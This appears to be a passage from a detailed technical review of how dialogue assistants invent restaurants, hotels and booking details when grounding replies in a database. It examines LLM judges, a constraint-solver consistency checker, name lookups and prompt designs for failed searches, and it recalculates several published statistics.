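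The 0.5% for failed bookings can't be right as printed, because 0.5% of 66 conversations is a third of one conversation. The other columns suggest the true number is one. The overall figure of 8.78% corresponds to 23 conversations, and 11.29% of 196 is closest to 22, which leaves one of the 66, or 1.5%. The figure for long conversations has a similar problem, since 3.17% of 75 is 2.4 conversations.

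Long conversations were far less likely to be correct throughout, and Labruna and colleagues suggest that the model may struggle to keep track of information from earlier turns. But much of the drop is expected because long conversations have more replies to get right, with an average of 3.3 checked replies compared with 2.2 in short ones. If every reply independently had the same 26% chance of being correct, short conversations would be fully correct about four times as often as long ones, and the reported ratio is about three and a half. The pass rates on the two separate tests barely change with length. The share of correct turns does fall, from 29% to 23%, so length may have some real effect, but showing that errors build up would require pass rates for the first reply, the second and so on.

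In their 2026 paper on checking dialogues with a constraint solver, Labruna and colleagues cite the 2024 study as showing that state-of-the-art open-source models produce "up to 59% of per dialogue disalignments" with the database. This figure appears to be the share of replies, not dialogues, that failed KB-Alignment (100% minus 41.46% is 58.54%). Around 91% of dialogues contained at least one reply that failed one of the tests. The plural "models" is also too broad, because the 2024 experiment tested only Llama 3 8B.

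### When no restaurant fits

KB-Grounding was 13 percentage points lower for failed bookings than for successful ones. Labruna and colleagues think this is probably because the model names restaurants that aren't in the database when none of the listed ones is suitable. They add that these restaurants may exist in Cambridge, which would make them unsupported by the database but not fabricated.

The pattern fits this explanation. An unlisted restaurant should lower KB-Grounding and leave KB-Alignment mostly unchanged, and the four-point gap in KB-Alignment is small enough to be chance. The 13-point gap in KB-Grounding would be unlikely to arise by chance if the replies were independent. Several replies come from each conversation, so they aren't independent, but the gap is probably real.

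The data don't isolate the cause, mainly because of how the researchers divided the conversations. "Successful" means that the original MultiWOZ conversation, held between two people in 2018, ended in a restaurant booking. The human clerk had the full table of 110 restaurants, while Llama 3's prompt included only 70 of them, chosen at random. If only one restaurant suited the tourist, there was a 36% chance that it was missing from the prompt. So some tourists in the "successful" group must have asked for something Llama 3 couldn't offer.

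The "failed" group may also be mixed, because it consists of conversations that led to no restaurant reservation, and some MultiWOZ tourists never wanted one. A tourist who only wants a restaurant's address or phone number asks for more details, which gives the model more chances to make one up.

The random reservation numbers also complicate the comparison, because they are not in the database and a strict judge would fail every reply that contains one. These replies are presumably more common when the tourist's instructions include a booking, which would lower KB-Grounding for the successful group and hide part of the gap.

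A shortage of suitable restaurants also can't explain most of the unsupported content. Of the 405 replies that failed KB-Grounding, 289 came from the successful group. Unless the random selection removed the only suitable restaurant for many of those tourists, Llama 3 was adding unsupported material even when it had a suitable restaurant's record.

A further check would be to sort the restaurant names in the replies into those among the 70, those among the other 40 in MultiWOZ, and those in neither group. This would count unsupported entities directly, and names from the 40 would be real restaurants that were probably in the model's training data. Another check would be to run the same request with and without a suitable restaurant in the prompt. Fault-injection experiments, which deliberately make a database search fail or return nothing, come closer to this second check.

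### GPT-4o as the judge

All the percentages in the results depend on GPT-4o's verdicts. Labruna and colleagues compared these with human verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two judges each pass 40% of replies. If they decided at random, they would both pass a reply 16% of the time and both fail it 36% of the time, so they would agree by chance 52% of the time. If they actually agree on 85% of replies, kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.69.

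| What the judges read | Judges compared | KB-Alignment | KB-Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole English dialogue, 10 restaurants | Two people | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Whole English dialogue, 10 restaurants | GPT-4o and people | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Whole dialogue, 70 restaurants | GPT-4o and people | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| One reply at a time, 70 restaurants | GPT-4o and people | 0.68 | 0.49 |

The first method gave GPT-4o a whole conversation with its records and asked for a list of verdicts, one per reply. It worked tolerably with ten restaurants, but with 70, GPT-4o's agreement with human verdicts on 30 conversations was close to chance. Labruna and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger database, but size was not the whole problem, because the one-at-a-time method also used all 70 records and did much better. GPT-4o may have matched verdicts to the wrong replies, since one missing entry in a list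 would shift all the later ones.

In the revised method, GPT-4o first checks whether a reply contains anything to verify. If it does, GPT-4o then evaluates KB-Alignment and KB-Grounding with separate prompts, for up to three calls per reply. The study's GPT-4o calls cost about $400 in total, which may be why the final results cover only a fifth of the dataset.

A kappa of 0.49, with pass rates near 40%, means that GPT-4o and the human annotators gave different KB-Grounding verdicts on roughly a quarter of replies. The paper doesn't report whether GPT-4o was mostly too strict or too lenient, so the true pass rate could be well above or below 38%. The agreement figures may also be slightly too high, because the researchers arrived at the final prompts after "extensive experimentation" and appear to have measured agreement on the same 30 conversations throughout. The human annotators also disagreed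 with each other about KB-Grounding, with a kappa of 0.59 in English, which is unsurprising given the River Bar example.

The whole-dialogue method gave a KB-Grounding rate of 38.59% across all 1,311 conversations, almost identical to the final 38.26%. But its verdicts on individual replies were almost unrelated to the human ones, so a believable average is not enough to show that a judge works.

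Later work reports broadly similar agreement for judges of tool-using assistants. In *ToolTurns*, kappa between people and a language-model judge was 0.68 on task success and 0.53 on dialogue quality, where the second figure gives partial credit for near misses. *PAUSE* (2026), a test of personal assistants, found that stronger judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people most often. GPT-5-mini matched the human verdict about 77% to 80% of the time, and tended to rely on the assistant's own record of its work instead of the reference answer in the judge's prompt. A judge that did the same for a restaurant assistant would accept a plausible restaurant name without looking it up.

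More information doesn't always help a judge, either. In *SAGE*, Khoury, Lin and Mishra (2026) planted errors in MultiWOZ conversations and asked GPT-4.1 judges to find them. Showing the judges the dialogue state from before and after each turn lowered their F1 by up to 0.09. A checker built from fixed rules and two small language models scored 0.866 on a mixture of errors, against 0.797 for the best GPT-4.1 judge. Khoury and colleagues acknowledge that the planted errors follow definitions the rules test directly, which probably favours the rules. The errors also concern the dialogue state, not the details of a venue. Still, looking up a restaurant's name and area is similarly mechanical, and a program could do that part of KB-Alignment without a language model once it had extracted the claims from the reply.

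### Newer models

No one appears to have directly repeated the Llama experiment with a newer model. The closest study is *TD-EVAL* (2025), in which GPT-4o rated how well replies from nine models agreed with the database results, on a scale from 1 to 5. On 100 MultiWOZ dialogues, the averages ranged from 3.58 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 4.54 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Llama 3.3 70B at 4.14. These averages don't show what share of replies were faulty, since a 4.5 could reflect a few serious errors or many slight ones. The task was also easier in one respect, because the models received the results of a database query instead of having to search a list of 70 restaurants.

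In that study, nearly 90% of the ratings from ten human annotators were a 4 or 5, which makes Cohen's kappa hard to interpret. If two judges each pass 90% of replies, chance agreement is already 82%, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44. If each passed 40%, the same agreement would give 0.79. As assistants improve, a judge's kappa can therefore fall even if the judge makes no more mistakes. *TD-EVAL* instead uses Gwet's AC1 and Randolph's kappa, which are less sensitive to skewed ratings. For database consistency, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.55 on AC1 and 0.50 on Randolph's kappa. Because the measures differ, these figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.49 from the Llama study.

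Newer models still invent data in this setting. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026) tested eight models on travel questions using an adapted MultiWOZ database. When a user asked which restaurants were open throughout a Thursday afternoon, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that La Mimosa was closed on Thursdays, although the search result in its prompt showed it open. Qwen3 30B told another user that trains ran every 30 minutes when they ran hourly, then listed an invented departure between each pair of real ones. The first reply would fail KB-Alignment. The second invents entities, since trains are entities in this database, and the model may have done this to justify the wrong answer it had already given. Kartáč and colleagues picked these examples from dialogues in which the model had answered incorrectly, and they don't report how often such inventions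 occur.

Rates for newer models exist for other tasks. *SRBench* (2026) asked models to predict the next item a customer would choose and counted predictions that were missing from the catalogue. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 had consistently low rates. GLM-3-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4 had much higher rates when given only five of a customer's past choices, reaching 17.52% on data from the review site Yelp. The missing items are unsupported entities in the strict sense, although the task involved no conversation.

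In *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), models explored databases and reported what they found. Among these findings, 4.08% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 0.95% of GPT-5.2's were true but unsupported by the data, while most models had none. These rates are far below Llama 3 8B's failure rate on KB-Grounding, but they count only true statements, so they would not include an invented restaurant.

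## Checking a whole dialogue with a constraint solver

GPT-4o judged each Llama 3 reply without seeing the earlier conversation. In their 2026 paper, Labruna and colleagues instead treat the whole conversation as a constraint satisfaction problem and check it with a conventional program.

A constraint satisfaction problem has variables (blanks to fill in), a finite list of possible values for each variable (its domain), and constraints that rule out some combinations of values. A solution gives every variable a value from its domain without breaking any constraint. In a sudoku, the variables are the empty cells, the domain of each is the digits 1 to 9, and the constraints forbid repeating a digit in a row, column or box. A proper sudoku has exactly one solution, but other constraint satisfaction problems can have many or none.

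In a dialogue, the variables are the places where the text mentions a slot value or a number of records, and the database supplies the possible values. Suppose the database lists two Italian restaurants, Mario in the east and Napoli in the centre, and the user wants Italian food in the centre. If the system replies "We have ___ restaurants available", the blank is a variable, and "one" is the only value that matches the database.

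The method finds the variables in a dialogue and works out which constraints apply to them. A solver then computes every set of values that satisfies all the constraints. If the dialogue's values are among these solutions, the dialogue is consistent. If they aren't, the solver finds the most similar solution, and the differences are the suggested corrections.

Labruna and Magnini (2024), in *Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue Consistency through Constraint Satisfaction*, first tried this on 131 restaurant dialogues. Both papers use MiniZinc, a language for describing constraint problems, and the Chuffed solver.

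### The six rules

The constraints come from six patterns. In the table, KB is the database, i is a record in it, V is the set of values a slot can take, ∃ means "there is", ¬ means "not", and # means "the number of".

| Rule | In words | In symbols | Variables affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | A value must be of the right type, so "north" can't be a kind of food | x₁ ∈ V | 100% |
| C2 | Mentions of the same slot value must stay the same throughout the dialogue | x₁ = x₂ | 66% |
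| C3 | Values of the same type in one utterance must differ, as in "We have x₁, x₂ or x₃ restaurants" | x₁ ≠ x₂, x₁ ≠ x₃, x₂ ≠ x₃ | 12% |
| C4 | If the text reports no match, the database must have none | ¬∃ i ∈ KB with value x₁ | 3% |
| C5 | If the text reports a match, the database must have at least one | ∃ i ∈ KB with values x₁, x₂ | 26% |
| C6 | If the text gives a number of matches, the database must have exactly that many | #{i ∈ KB with value x₂} = x₁ | 46% |

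The last column covers 9,281 variables in 950 MultiWOZ dialogues. Labruna and colleagues also used these dialogues to test Llama and GPT models. Only C4, C5 and C6 compare the dialogue's claims with particular records. C4 guards against the opposite of inventing a venue, as when a system says "There are no Italian restaurants" although its database lists two.

Some of the rules don't work if taken literally. Suppose a system correctly replies that one restaurant is in the centre and another is in the centre too. C2 requires the two areas to be the same, and C3 requires them to be different, so no solution exists. The program presumably applies C3 only where the original values differ, but the definition doesn't include that condition.

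### Three Spanish restaurants, or two

The paper's main example uses this database:

| Name | Area | Food | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taberna | centre | Spanish | cheap |
| Espana | centre | Spanish | moderate |
| Beirut | centre | Lebanese | cheap |

The user asks for a restaurant serving Spanish food. The system answers that there are three, "one is cheap and the other is moderate price range", and asks which price the user prefers. The user wants a cheap Spanish restaurant in any area. The system replies that Beirut is cheap and serves Lebanese food.

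Labruna and colleagues number "Lebanese" as the eleventh variable, which fits if the name Beirut also counts as a variable. The eleven would then be four mentions of food (Spanish three times and Lebanese once), four of price (cheap, moderate, cheap, cheap), one number (three), one area (any) and one name (Beirut).

"Three" breaks C6 because the database has only two Spanish restaurants. "Lebanese" breaks C2 because the user asked for Spanish food. The second reply would be acceptable on its own, since Beirut is cheap and Lebanese, so a checker needs the user's request to find the error.

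The paper doesn't list the solutions, but the example is small enough to solve by hand. With "any" left unchanged, four variables each have two possible foods, another four each have two possible prices, and there are four possible numbers (zero to three) and three possible names. That makes 2⁴ × 2⁴ × 4 × 3 = 3,072 combinations.

A solver can discard most of them without trying each one. By C2, all four foods must be the same. If that food were Lebanese, the first reply would need a cheap Lebanese restaurant and a moderate one, but the database has only Beirut. The food must therefore be Spanish, and the number must be two. This leaves two solutions:

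- **Taberna:** the user wants a cheap restaurant, and the system offers Taberna. This changes three values in the dialogue: "three" to "two", "Lebanese" to "Spanish", and "Beirut" to "Taberna".
- **Espana:** the user wants a moderate restaurant, and the system offers Espana. This changes seven values, because all four prices change as well.

The first solution is closer to the original, and its three changes are the ones Labruna and colleagues suggest. The method replaces values but doesn't rewrite the sentence around them, so a correction can leave awkward wording.

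This example depends on knowing that "Lebanese" should match "Spanish". C2 covers mentions of the same value, but in the finished dialogue these values are different. Researchers who start from a correct conversation can easily link the two because they know that both places originally had the same value. A new reply from a live system has no original, so another program would have to work out that the reply was meant to answer the request for Spanish food. The six rules don't include a way to do this.

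The smallest correction can also be the wrong one. In a shorter dialogue, the user might ask for Spanish food and the system might reply, "Beirut serves Lebanese food." Correcting the reply would take two changes, to the name and the food. Changing the user's request from Spanish to Lebanese would take only one, so the solver would choose that. Under the six rules, the user's words are variables that can change like any others, but a practical version would have to hold them fixed.

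### The test on 108 dialogues

Labruna and colleagues tested whether the detector could tell consistent conversations from inconsistent ones. They used 108 pairs, each with a MultiWOZ 2.3 conversation and a small database chosen to suit it. Half of the conversations were consistent. They made the other half inconsistent by randomly changing slot values so that they violated the database constraints.

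| Source of the variables | Accuracy | Correct out of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 50.0% | 54 |
| MultiWOZ annotations, whole dialogue | 91.6% | 99 |
| MultiWOZ annotations, one turn at a time | 79.0% | about 85 |
| GPT-4o, whole dialogue | 75.9% | 82 |

The turn-by-turn version marks a dialogue inconsistent if any turn fails. It can't catch errors like the Beirut recommendation, where two turns conflict but each is acceptable alone. The 13-point drop therefore supports checking the dialogue as a whole.

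Only the GPT-4o version would work without human annotations, so 75.9% is the relevant figure for a real system. Labruna and colleagues attribute its errors mainly to faulty extraction of variables. Because the sample is small, the margin of error on 75.9% is about eight percentage points either way. This result differs from the turn-by-turn one by only about three dialogues, too few to show which method is better.

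The rules achieved 91.6% under favourable conditions, with the variables already labelled. The researchers planted errors that violated database constraints, and the solver tests those same constraints. They also used the solver, along with manual inspection, to choose the consistent dialogues. About 10% of the original MultiWOZ dialogues they examined were inconsistent because of annotation errors, and they removed these. This probably removed some dialogues that would have caused false alarms.

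MultiWOZ 2.3 is a corrected edition, yet roughly 10% of these human conversations still did not match their labels or the database. This matters for anyone who uses MultiWOZ as a standard of correctness. The error may be in a label rather than in what the clerk wrote, but an automatic checker that relies on the labels will flag the conversation either way.

The paper doesn't report how the detector's errors split between false alarms and missed inconsistencies. The split matters a lot in practice because real dialogues won't divide evenly into consistent and inconsistent ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 dialogues are inconsistent and the GPT-4o version is right 75.9% of the time on both kinds. It would catch 76 of the 100 but also flag 217 of the 900 consistent ones, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct. With 91.6% accuracy on both kinds, slightly more than half would be correct.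 For an assistant that makes errors in most of its dialogues, as Llama 3 8B did, most alarms would be correct, but an engineer would learn little from them.

### When the name isn't a variable

The test has no separate result for invented venues. The errors it uses are altered slot values, and an altered value may well be a real one in the wrong place, such as "Lebanese" for "Spanish". A venue name from outside the database is a harder case. The method defines a variable as text that refers to a slot value in the database or to a number of records, so an unknown name may never become a variable.

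The prompts for GPT-4o make this more likely. GPT-4o was first prompted to find areas, foods, prices, departure points and destinations in "the given user utterance", then to refine the result and keep only areas, foods and prices. Neither prompt mentions venue names, numbers of matches or the system's replies. GPT-4o also received a template based on MultiWOZ's annotations, which may have led it to extract more than the prompts list. But if it followed the prompts strictly, C6 would have had no numbers to check.

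In the example that accompanies the 2024 forerunner's prompt, the records list area, food and price but no names. A system turn in the dialogue reads "Restaurant one seven serves [MASK] food" and gives a phone number. Only the food is a variable, so replacing the restaurant's name or phone number with an invented one would not change the solver's result.

In the database of three hotels, the only cheap one is Alder House in the north. If a user asks for a cheap hotel in the south and the system offers Elm Court, the invented hotel, C5 can catch the error even without the name, because the database has no cheap hotel in the south. But if the user asks for a cheap hotel in the north, the solver would accept Elm Court because Alder House matches the request, as happens with the Inform score.

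If the name is a variable, the solver flags both replies. For the request in the north, it also correctly replaces Elm Court with Alder House. For the request in the south, the nearest solution is again Alder House, but it requires changing "south" to "north" in both the reply and the user's request. The correct reply is that nothing matches, which the solver cannot produce by replacing values in "Elm Court is a cheap hotel in the south".

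The paper gives two different rules for dialogues that have no solution. For example, a system with the same three hotels might say, "We have hotels in the north, south and west." This requires three different areas, but the database has hotels only in the north and centre, so no solution exists. In the description of the method, the values should then be empty or absent from the database, which would let "south" and "west" count as consistent. In the experiment, a dialogue with no solution is classed as inconsistent.

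The first rule makes sense for a test in which a language model fills in blanks, since a model with no valid answer should leave them empty. It is dangerous for a detector, because an invented value is by definition absent from the database. In the 2024 study, each dialogue came with one relevant restaurant and up to eight random ones, and 56 of the 131 dialogues had no solution. A complete database would probably produce fewer such cases.

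### Looking up the name instead

A simpler alternative is to extract each venue name from the replies and look it up in the database, which requires no constraints or search for solutions. The next table compares the two methods on replies about the three hotels, assuming that each method correctly extracts what it needs and that C5 applies to names as well as to areas and prices. In the first and last cases, the user wants a cheap hotel in the north.

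| Reply | Name lookup | Solver without names | Solver with names |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Elm Court is a cheap hotel in the north" | caught | missed | caught |
| "Elm Court is a cheap hotel in the south" | caught | caught | caught |
| "Alder House is a moderate hotel in the north" | missed | missed | caught |
| "There are two cheap hotels in the south" | missed | caught | caught |
| "There are no cheap hotels in the north" | missed | caught | caught |

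For catching invented venues alone, the lookup is better than the solver as GPT-4o's prompts set it up, and much simpler. The solver is useful for everything else that can go wrong with a real venue. The two are easy to combine because a name that fails the lookup is already an error, and one that passes can go to the solver as a variable. Neither would catch an invented booking reference without a record of bookings to compare it with.

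The result of a lookup also depends on what it searches. *Know Thy Strengths* (2021) uses a simple lookup to test programs that track the dialogue state. A named entity scores 1 if it appears in the dialogue history and 0 if it doesn't. That works for a restaurant the user has already mentioned, but it would be the wrong test for a recommendation. A good recommendation often introduces a name that is new to the conversation, and an invented name would pass once the system had used it.

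Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, tested a more flexible form of lookup called TeQHallu. A language model turns the reference text into a database, writes queries to check the claims in a reply, and compares the results with its own initial judgment. On RAGTruth, which covers question answering, summaries and descriptions of businesses, the full method had an F1 of 71.3 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A strict version that compared only entity identifiers scored 39.7, below the 61.6 the model scored by just reading the text and giving a verdict.

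That result is a reason not to use exact matching as a general hallucination detector, but it is less relevant to looking up hotel names. RAGTruth includes many errors that don't involve a wrong entity. The model also had to build the database itself, whereas a booking service already has a table of hotels. When Vukovic and colleagues checked 150 reference documents by hand, they found that 22 of the resulting databases were incomplete.

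Vukovic and colleagues also tried the method on 210 task-oriented dialogues that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated, some of them based on MultiWOZ. F1 was between 57 and 58 with each of three models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this was up from 53.5, mostly because the model alone had marked nearly everything as hallucinated. But in the main test, the database came from the dialogue being checked. If a reply in that dialogue recommended Elm Court, Elm Court could enter the database and then pass the check. Building one database from all of MultiWOZ lowered F1 slightly, to 56.8, which they attribute to overly strict checks.

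Language models can also look for contradictions without queries or formal rules. *Improving Consistency Identification in Task-oriented Dialogue Through Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) uses three copies of a model to check a reply, one against the user's query, one against the earlier conversation, and one against the database. The copies then exchange verdicts and judge again. On the test set that Qin and colleagues built in 2021, GPT-4o got all three labels right for at most 58.4% of samples, far below the human experts. Llama 3.1 8B reached at most 30.1%. GPT-4o did better on database contradictions alone, with an F1 of up to 0.84. These scores aren't comparable with the solver's 75.9%, which comes from different dialogues and a single yes-or-no verdict.

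## Replies when the database has no answer

Llama 3 added more unsupported material in failed bookings than in successful ones, but that experiment couldn't establish whether a missing restaurant was the reason. A more direct test is to fix what the database returns and then read the reply. Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues did this with six open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemma-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5. All six had about 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. (The full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, so the study must have used one of its much smaller offshoots.)

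### Four database results and three prompts

The researchers took the first user message from conversations in MultiWOZ 2.2 and SGD and paired it with an artificial database result. They used four kinds of result, with 100 messages for each kind in each dataset. For a user who wants a cheap hotel in the south, the four would look like this:

| Result | What the model receives | What it should do |
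|---|---|---|
| Clean | A valid hotel record | Offer the hotel |
| Empty | No records | Admit that nothing matches and offer to relax a condition |
| Wrong domain | Records of another kind, such as trains | Notice the mismatch and check what the user wants |
| API error | A timeout or server error | Apologise and ask the user to try again |

This design makes clear what information each model had. It also makes the test narrow, because each conversation ends after one reply and the mix of failures may differ in real databases.

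Each model answered the same messages under three prompts. **Naive** gives the model the raw database result without guidance. **Inform** adds an instruction not to hallucinate and to acknowledge failures honestly. **Guided-Retry** gives a separate instruction for each database status. For "wrong_domain", for example, the model should point out that the result seems to come from the wrong domain and ask the user to confirm the request. The prompt also contains a general ban: "NEVER fabricate a booking reference, venue name, or confirmation detail." Guided-Retry is only a longer prompt. Despite its name, it doesn't repeat the search, and the model still writes one reply.

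The wrong-domain instruction depends on a status field that already identifies the error. A real system that searched the trains table for a hotel would probably report a successful search, since it found trains. Some other program would have to detect the error before this part of Guided-Retry could help.

A program measured hallucination by searching the replies for text patterns (regular expressions) that indicate a fabricated result. It didn't need to look up names, because when the database returns nothing, any hotel the model presents as a match is unsupported. The patterns can miss a fabrication that is worded unusually and flag a harmless sentence that resembles one. They also cover invented confirmations and booking details, so the hallucination rate doesn't measure invented venues alone.

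### Recalculating the headline rate

Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues report that models with the Naive prompt hallucinated on 30.5% of failure turns on MultiWOZ, and that Guided-Retry cut this to 15.3%. These figures don't match the paper's results for the three kinds of failure. With the Naive prompt, the models hallucinated on 34.3% of empty results, 47.8% of wrong-domain results and 39.7% of errors, and the average of these rates can't be lower than all three, as 30.5% is.

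The reported figure does match an average that includes the clean turns, on which the hallucination rate was zero:

- Naive, all four conditions: (34.3 + 47.8 + 39.7 + 0) / 4 = 30.5%
- Naive, three failures: (34.3 + 47.8 + 39.7) / 3 = 40.6%
- Guided-Retry, all four conditions: (26.3 + 20.8 + 14.2 + 0) / 4 = 15.3%
- Guided-Retry, three failures: (26.3 + 20.8 + 14.2) / 3 = 20.4%

The same calculation works for SGD and for the Inform prompt, whose rates by failure type appear in a conference poster by Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues. The last column below is recalculated from their results.

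| Dataset and prompt | Empty | Wrong domain | API error | Reported rate | Average over four conditions | Average over three failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ, Naive | 34.3% | 47.8% | 39.7% | 30.5% | 30.5% | 40.6% |
| MultiWOZ, Inform | 28% | 30% | 25% | 20.6% | 20.8% | 27.7% |
| MultiWOZ, Guided-Retry | 26.3% | 20.8% | 14.2% | 15.3% | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| SGD, Naive | 23% | 31% | 29% | 20.9% | 20.8% | 27.7% |
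| SGD, Inform | 13% | 23% | 20% | 14.0% | 14.0% | 18.7% |
| SGD, Guided-Retry | 18% | 17% | 14% | 12.2% | 12.3% | 16.3% |

The results for individual models also suggest that the rates were calculated out of 400 replies, not 300. Gemma-2's reported rate with the Naive prompt on MultiWOZ is 12.5%, which is exactly 50 replies out of 400. Out of the 300 failure turns, it would be 37.5 replies, which is impossible. The other models' rates also correspond to whole numbers of replies out of 400.

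When the database failed, these models hallucinated on about 41% of MultiWOZ turns with no guidance and about 20% with Guided-Retry. Guided-Retry therefore cut the rate by about half on MultiWOZ, and it cut the rate by about two fifths on SGD. These relative reductions are the same whether or not clean turns are counted, because including clean turns lowers both rates by the same proportion.

The zero for clean turns may result from how the program counts. The hallucination rate is defined only for non-clean turns, so the program may not have checked for inventions when the database returned a valid record. The count might therefore omit unsupported details about a suitable venue, which Llama 3 8B often added in the restaurant experiment.

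### Results for each model

The next table gives each model's rate on the 300 failure turns, calculated by converting the reported percentages back into reply counts and dividing by 300. For example, DeepSeek-R1's reported 5.8% on MultiWOZ is 23 replies out of 400, or 7.7% of 300.

| Model | MultiWOZ, Naive | MultiWOZ, Inform | MultiWOZ, Guided-Retry | SGD, Naive | SGD, Inform | SGD, Guided-Retry |
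|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.3% | 28.0% | 7.7% | 44.3% | 20.3% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-2 | 16.7% | 13.7% | 9.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3 | 38.0% | 25.3% | 21.7% | 23.0% | 15.7% | 12.7% |
| Mistral | 41.0% | 27.7% | 19.7% | 24.7% | 15.7% | 11.7% |
| Phi-3 | 59.3% | 41.3% | 47.0% | 43.0% | 33.7% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 17.7% | 22.3% | 19.3% | 9.0% |

Phi-3 is the clear exception. The short Inform prompt helped it on both datasets, but the longer procedure helped less on MultiWOZ and made its results on SGD worse than with no guidance. Phi-3 produced about half of the hallucinations that remained under Guided-Retry on SGD. The other five models' average hallucination rate fell from 36.9% to 15.1% on MultiWOZ and from 24.8% to 9.6% on SGD, a reduction of around 60% on each. An average over all six models hides this difference, so engineers have to test a prompt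 on the particular model they plan to use.

DeepSeek-R1 improved the most, but many of its replies contained no apology or acknowledgement. Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues call this a "silent failure" and include it in a "user friction" score for each reply. The score adds two points for a hallucination, one for a false commitment and one for a silent failure, up to a maximum of three. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.49 on MultiWOZ with Guided-Retry. Hallucinations account for only about 0.12 of that, and the program detected no false commitments, so the rest must come from silent failures, which occurred in about 150 replies, or half of the failure turns. Gemma-2's friction score rose from 0.29 to 0.41, although the model hallucinated less.

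Llama-3 did the reverse. With Guided-Retry, a keyword check counted 99.8% of its MultiWOZ replies (399 of 400) as taking the appropriate action. Text patterns flagged 65 replies as containing a hallucination, so at least 64 must have counted as both appropriate and hallucinated. These could include replies such as "Sorry, nothing matches, but Elm Court is available" and honest replies that happened to match one of the patterns. The two automatic scores don't show which was more common.

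The improvements for most models are too large to be due to chance, but one of the significance claims is wrong. The researchers compared Guided-Retry with Naive on the same turns using McNemar's test, which considers only the turns where the prompts' outcomes differed. They report p < 0.001 for every model on both datasets. On SGD, however, Gemma-2 went from 29 hallucinations to 23. Even in the most favourable case, where six turns improved and none got worse, p is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. There is little evidence that the longer prompt, Guided-Retry, helped Gemma-2 on SGD.

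### Empty results are the hardest case for Guided-Retry

Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues call wrong-domain retrieval the hardest failure on both datasets. This is true with the Naive prompt, but with Guided-Retry, empty results have the highest rate on MultiWOZ, at 26.3%, compared with 20.8% for the wrong domain and 14.2% for errors. Empty results are also highest on SGD, but their rate of 18% is practically the same as the next highest, 17%.

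On MultiWOZ, Guided-Retry cut hallucinations by more than half after wrong-domain results and errors, but by less than a quarter after empty results. Most of that smaller reduction came from Inform, which simply asks the model to be honest and lowered the rate from 34.3% to about 28%. On SGD, the hallucination rate after empty results was lower with Inform (13%) than with Guided-Retry (18%).

This matters because an empty result is not really a fault. Servers time out occasionally, but users often ask for combinations that don't exist.

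The difference may arise partly because an apology for an error needs no details, whereas an offer to relax a search condition invites them. If a user wants a cheap hotel in the south and there are none, the model can safely ask, "Shall I look in the north?" If it instead says, "There are some nice places in the north," it is making an unsupported claim, because the search returned nothing about the north. A database could prevent this by returning near matches along with the empty result, which would give the model a hotel to suggest, such as Alder House.

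The patterns may also flag harmless suggestions more often after an empty result. The human check gives some reason to suspect this.

### What nine annotators found in 60 replies

Nine people read 60 replies from the three failure conditions without knowing which prompt or failure had produced them. They marked each reply that made a false commitment, which included presenting a specific result that the database hadn't returned. They agreed strongly, with a kappa of 0.77. The majority found false commitments in six replies.

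| Replies | False commitments | Replies read |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 4 | 21 |
| Inform | 2 | 19 |
| Guided-Retry | 0 | 20 |
| Empty result | 0 | 19 |
| Wrong domain | 3 | 21 |
| API error | 3 | 20 |

The counts follow from the published percentages. The order of the prompts is encouraging, but a difference of four against zero could be due to chance in samples of this size.

More surprisingly, the annotators found no false commitments in a sample of 19 replies to empty database results. Averaged over the three prompts, the text patterns flagged about 30% of such replies on MultiWOZ and 18% on SGD, so a typical sample of 19 should have contained three to six hallucinations. Even at the lower rate, a sample of this size would contain none only about 2% of the time. The sample may have been unusual, or many of the flagged replies may have contained something milder than a claim that a specific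 hotel was available, such as a vague suggestion. Either way, the 26.3% rate is not a reliable estimate of the share of replies that invented a hotel.

The automatic check for false commitments, by contrast, flags too few replies. It flagged fewer than 2% of failure replies for every model and prompt, while the annotators found false commitments in 10%, so it evidently misses most of what people notice. The check and the human ratings both put Guided-Retry first, which Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues treat as support for the check. But the check gave Inform a very slightly worse average than Naive. Nobody tested the hallucination patterns against human judgments, so the headline rate has no direct validation. It would be better to give annotators a few hundred replies with the database results and ask them to mark every venue name missing from the results.

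### A pet-friendly Wagamama

A search can also fail because the database has no column for what the user wants to know. If a user asks whether Bell Hotel accepts dogs, and the hotel table lists only area and price, the system has nothing to look up. A truthful system would say that it doesn't know.

The people who played tourists for MultiWOZ seldom raised such questions because their instructions told them what to ask for. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing User Familiarity Bias in Task-Oriented Dialogue via Interactive Evaluation*, argue that this makes benchmark users unrealistically familiar with the system. To test what happens when users don't know the system's limits, they recruited 20 employees of a technology company. Ten received ordinary MultiWOZ goals for restaurants and hotels ("closed goals"). The other ten received "open goals", which combined part of an ordinary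 goal with up to two requests the system couldn't handle, such as wheelchair access, gluten-free food, a cancellation policy or a pet-friendly venue.

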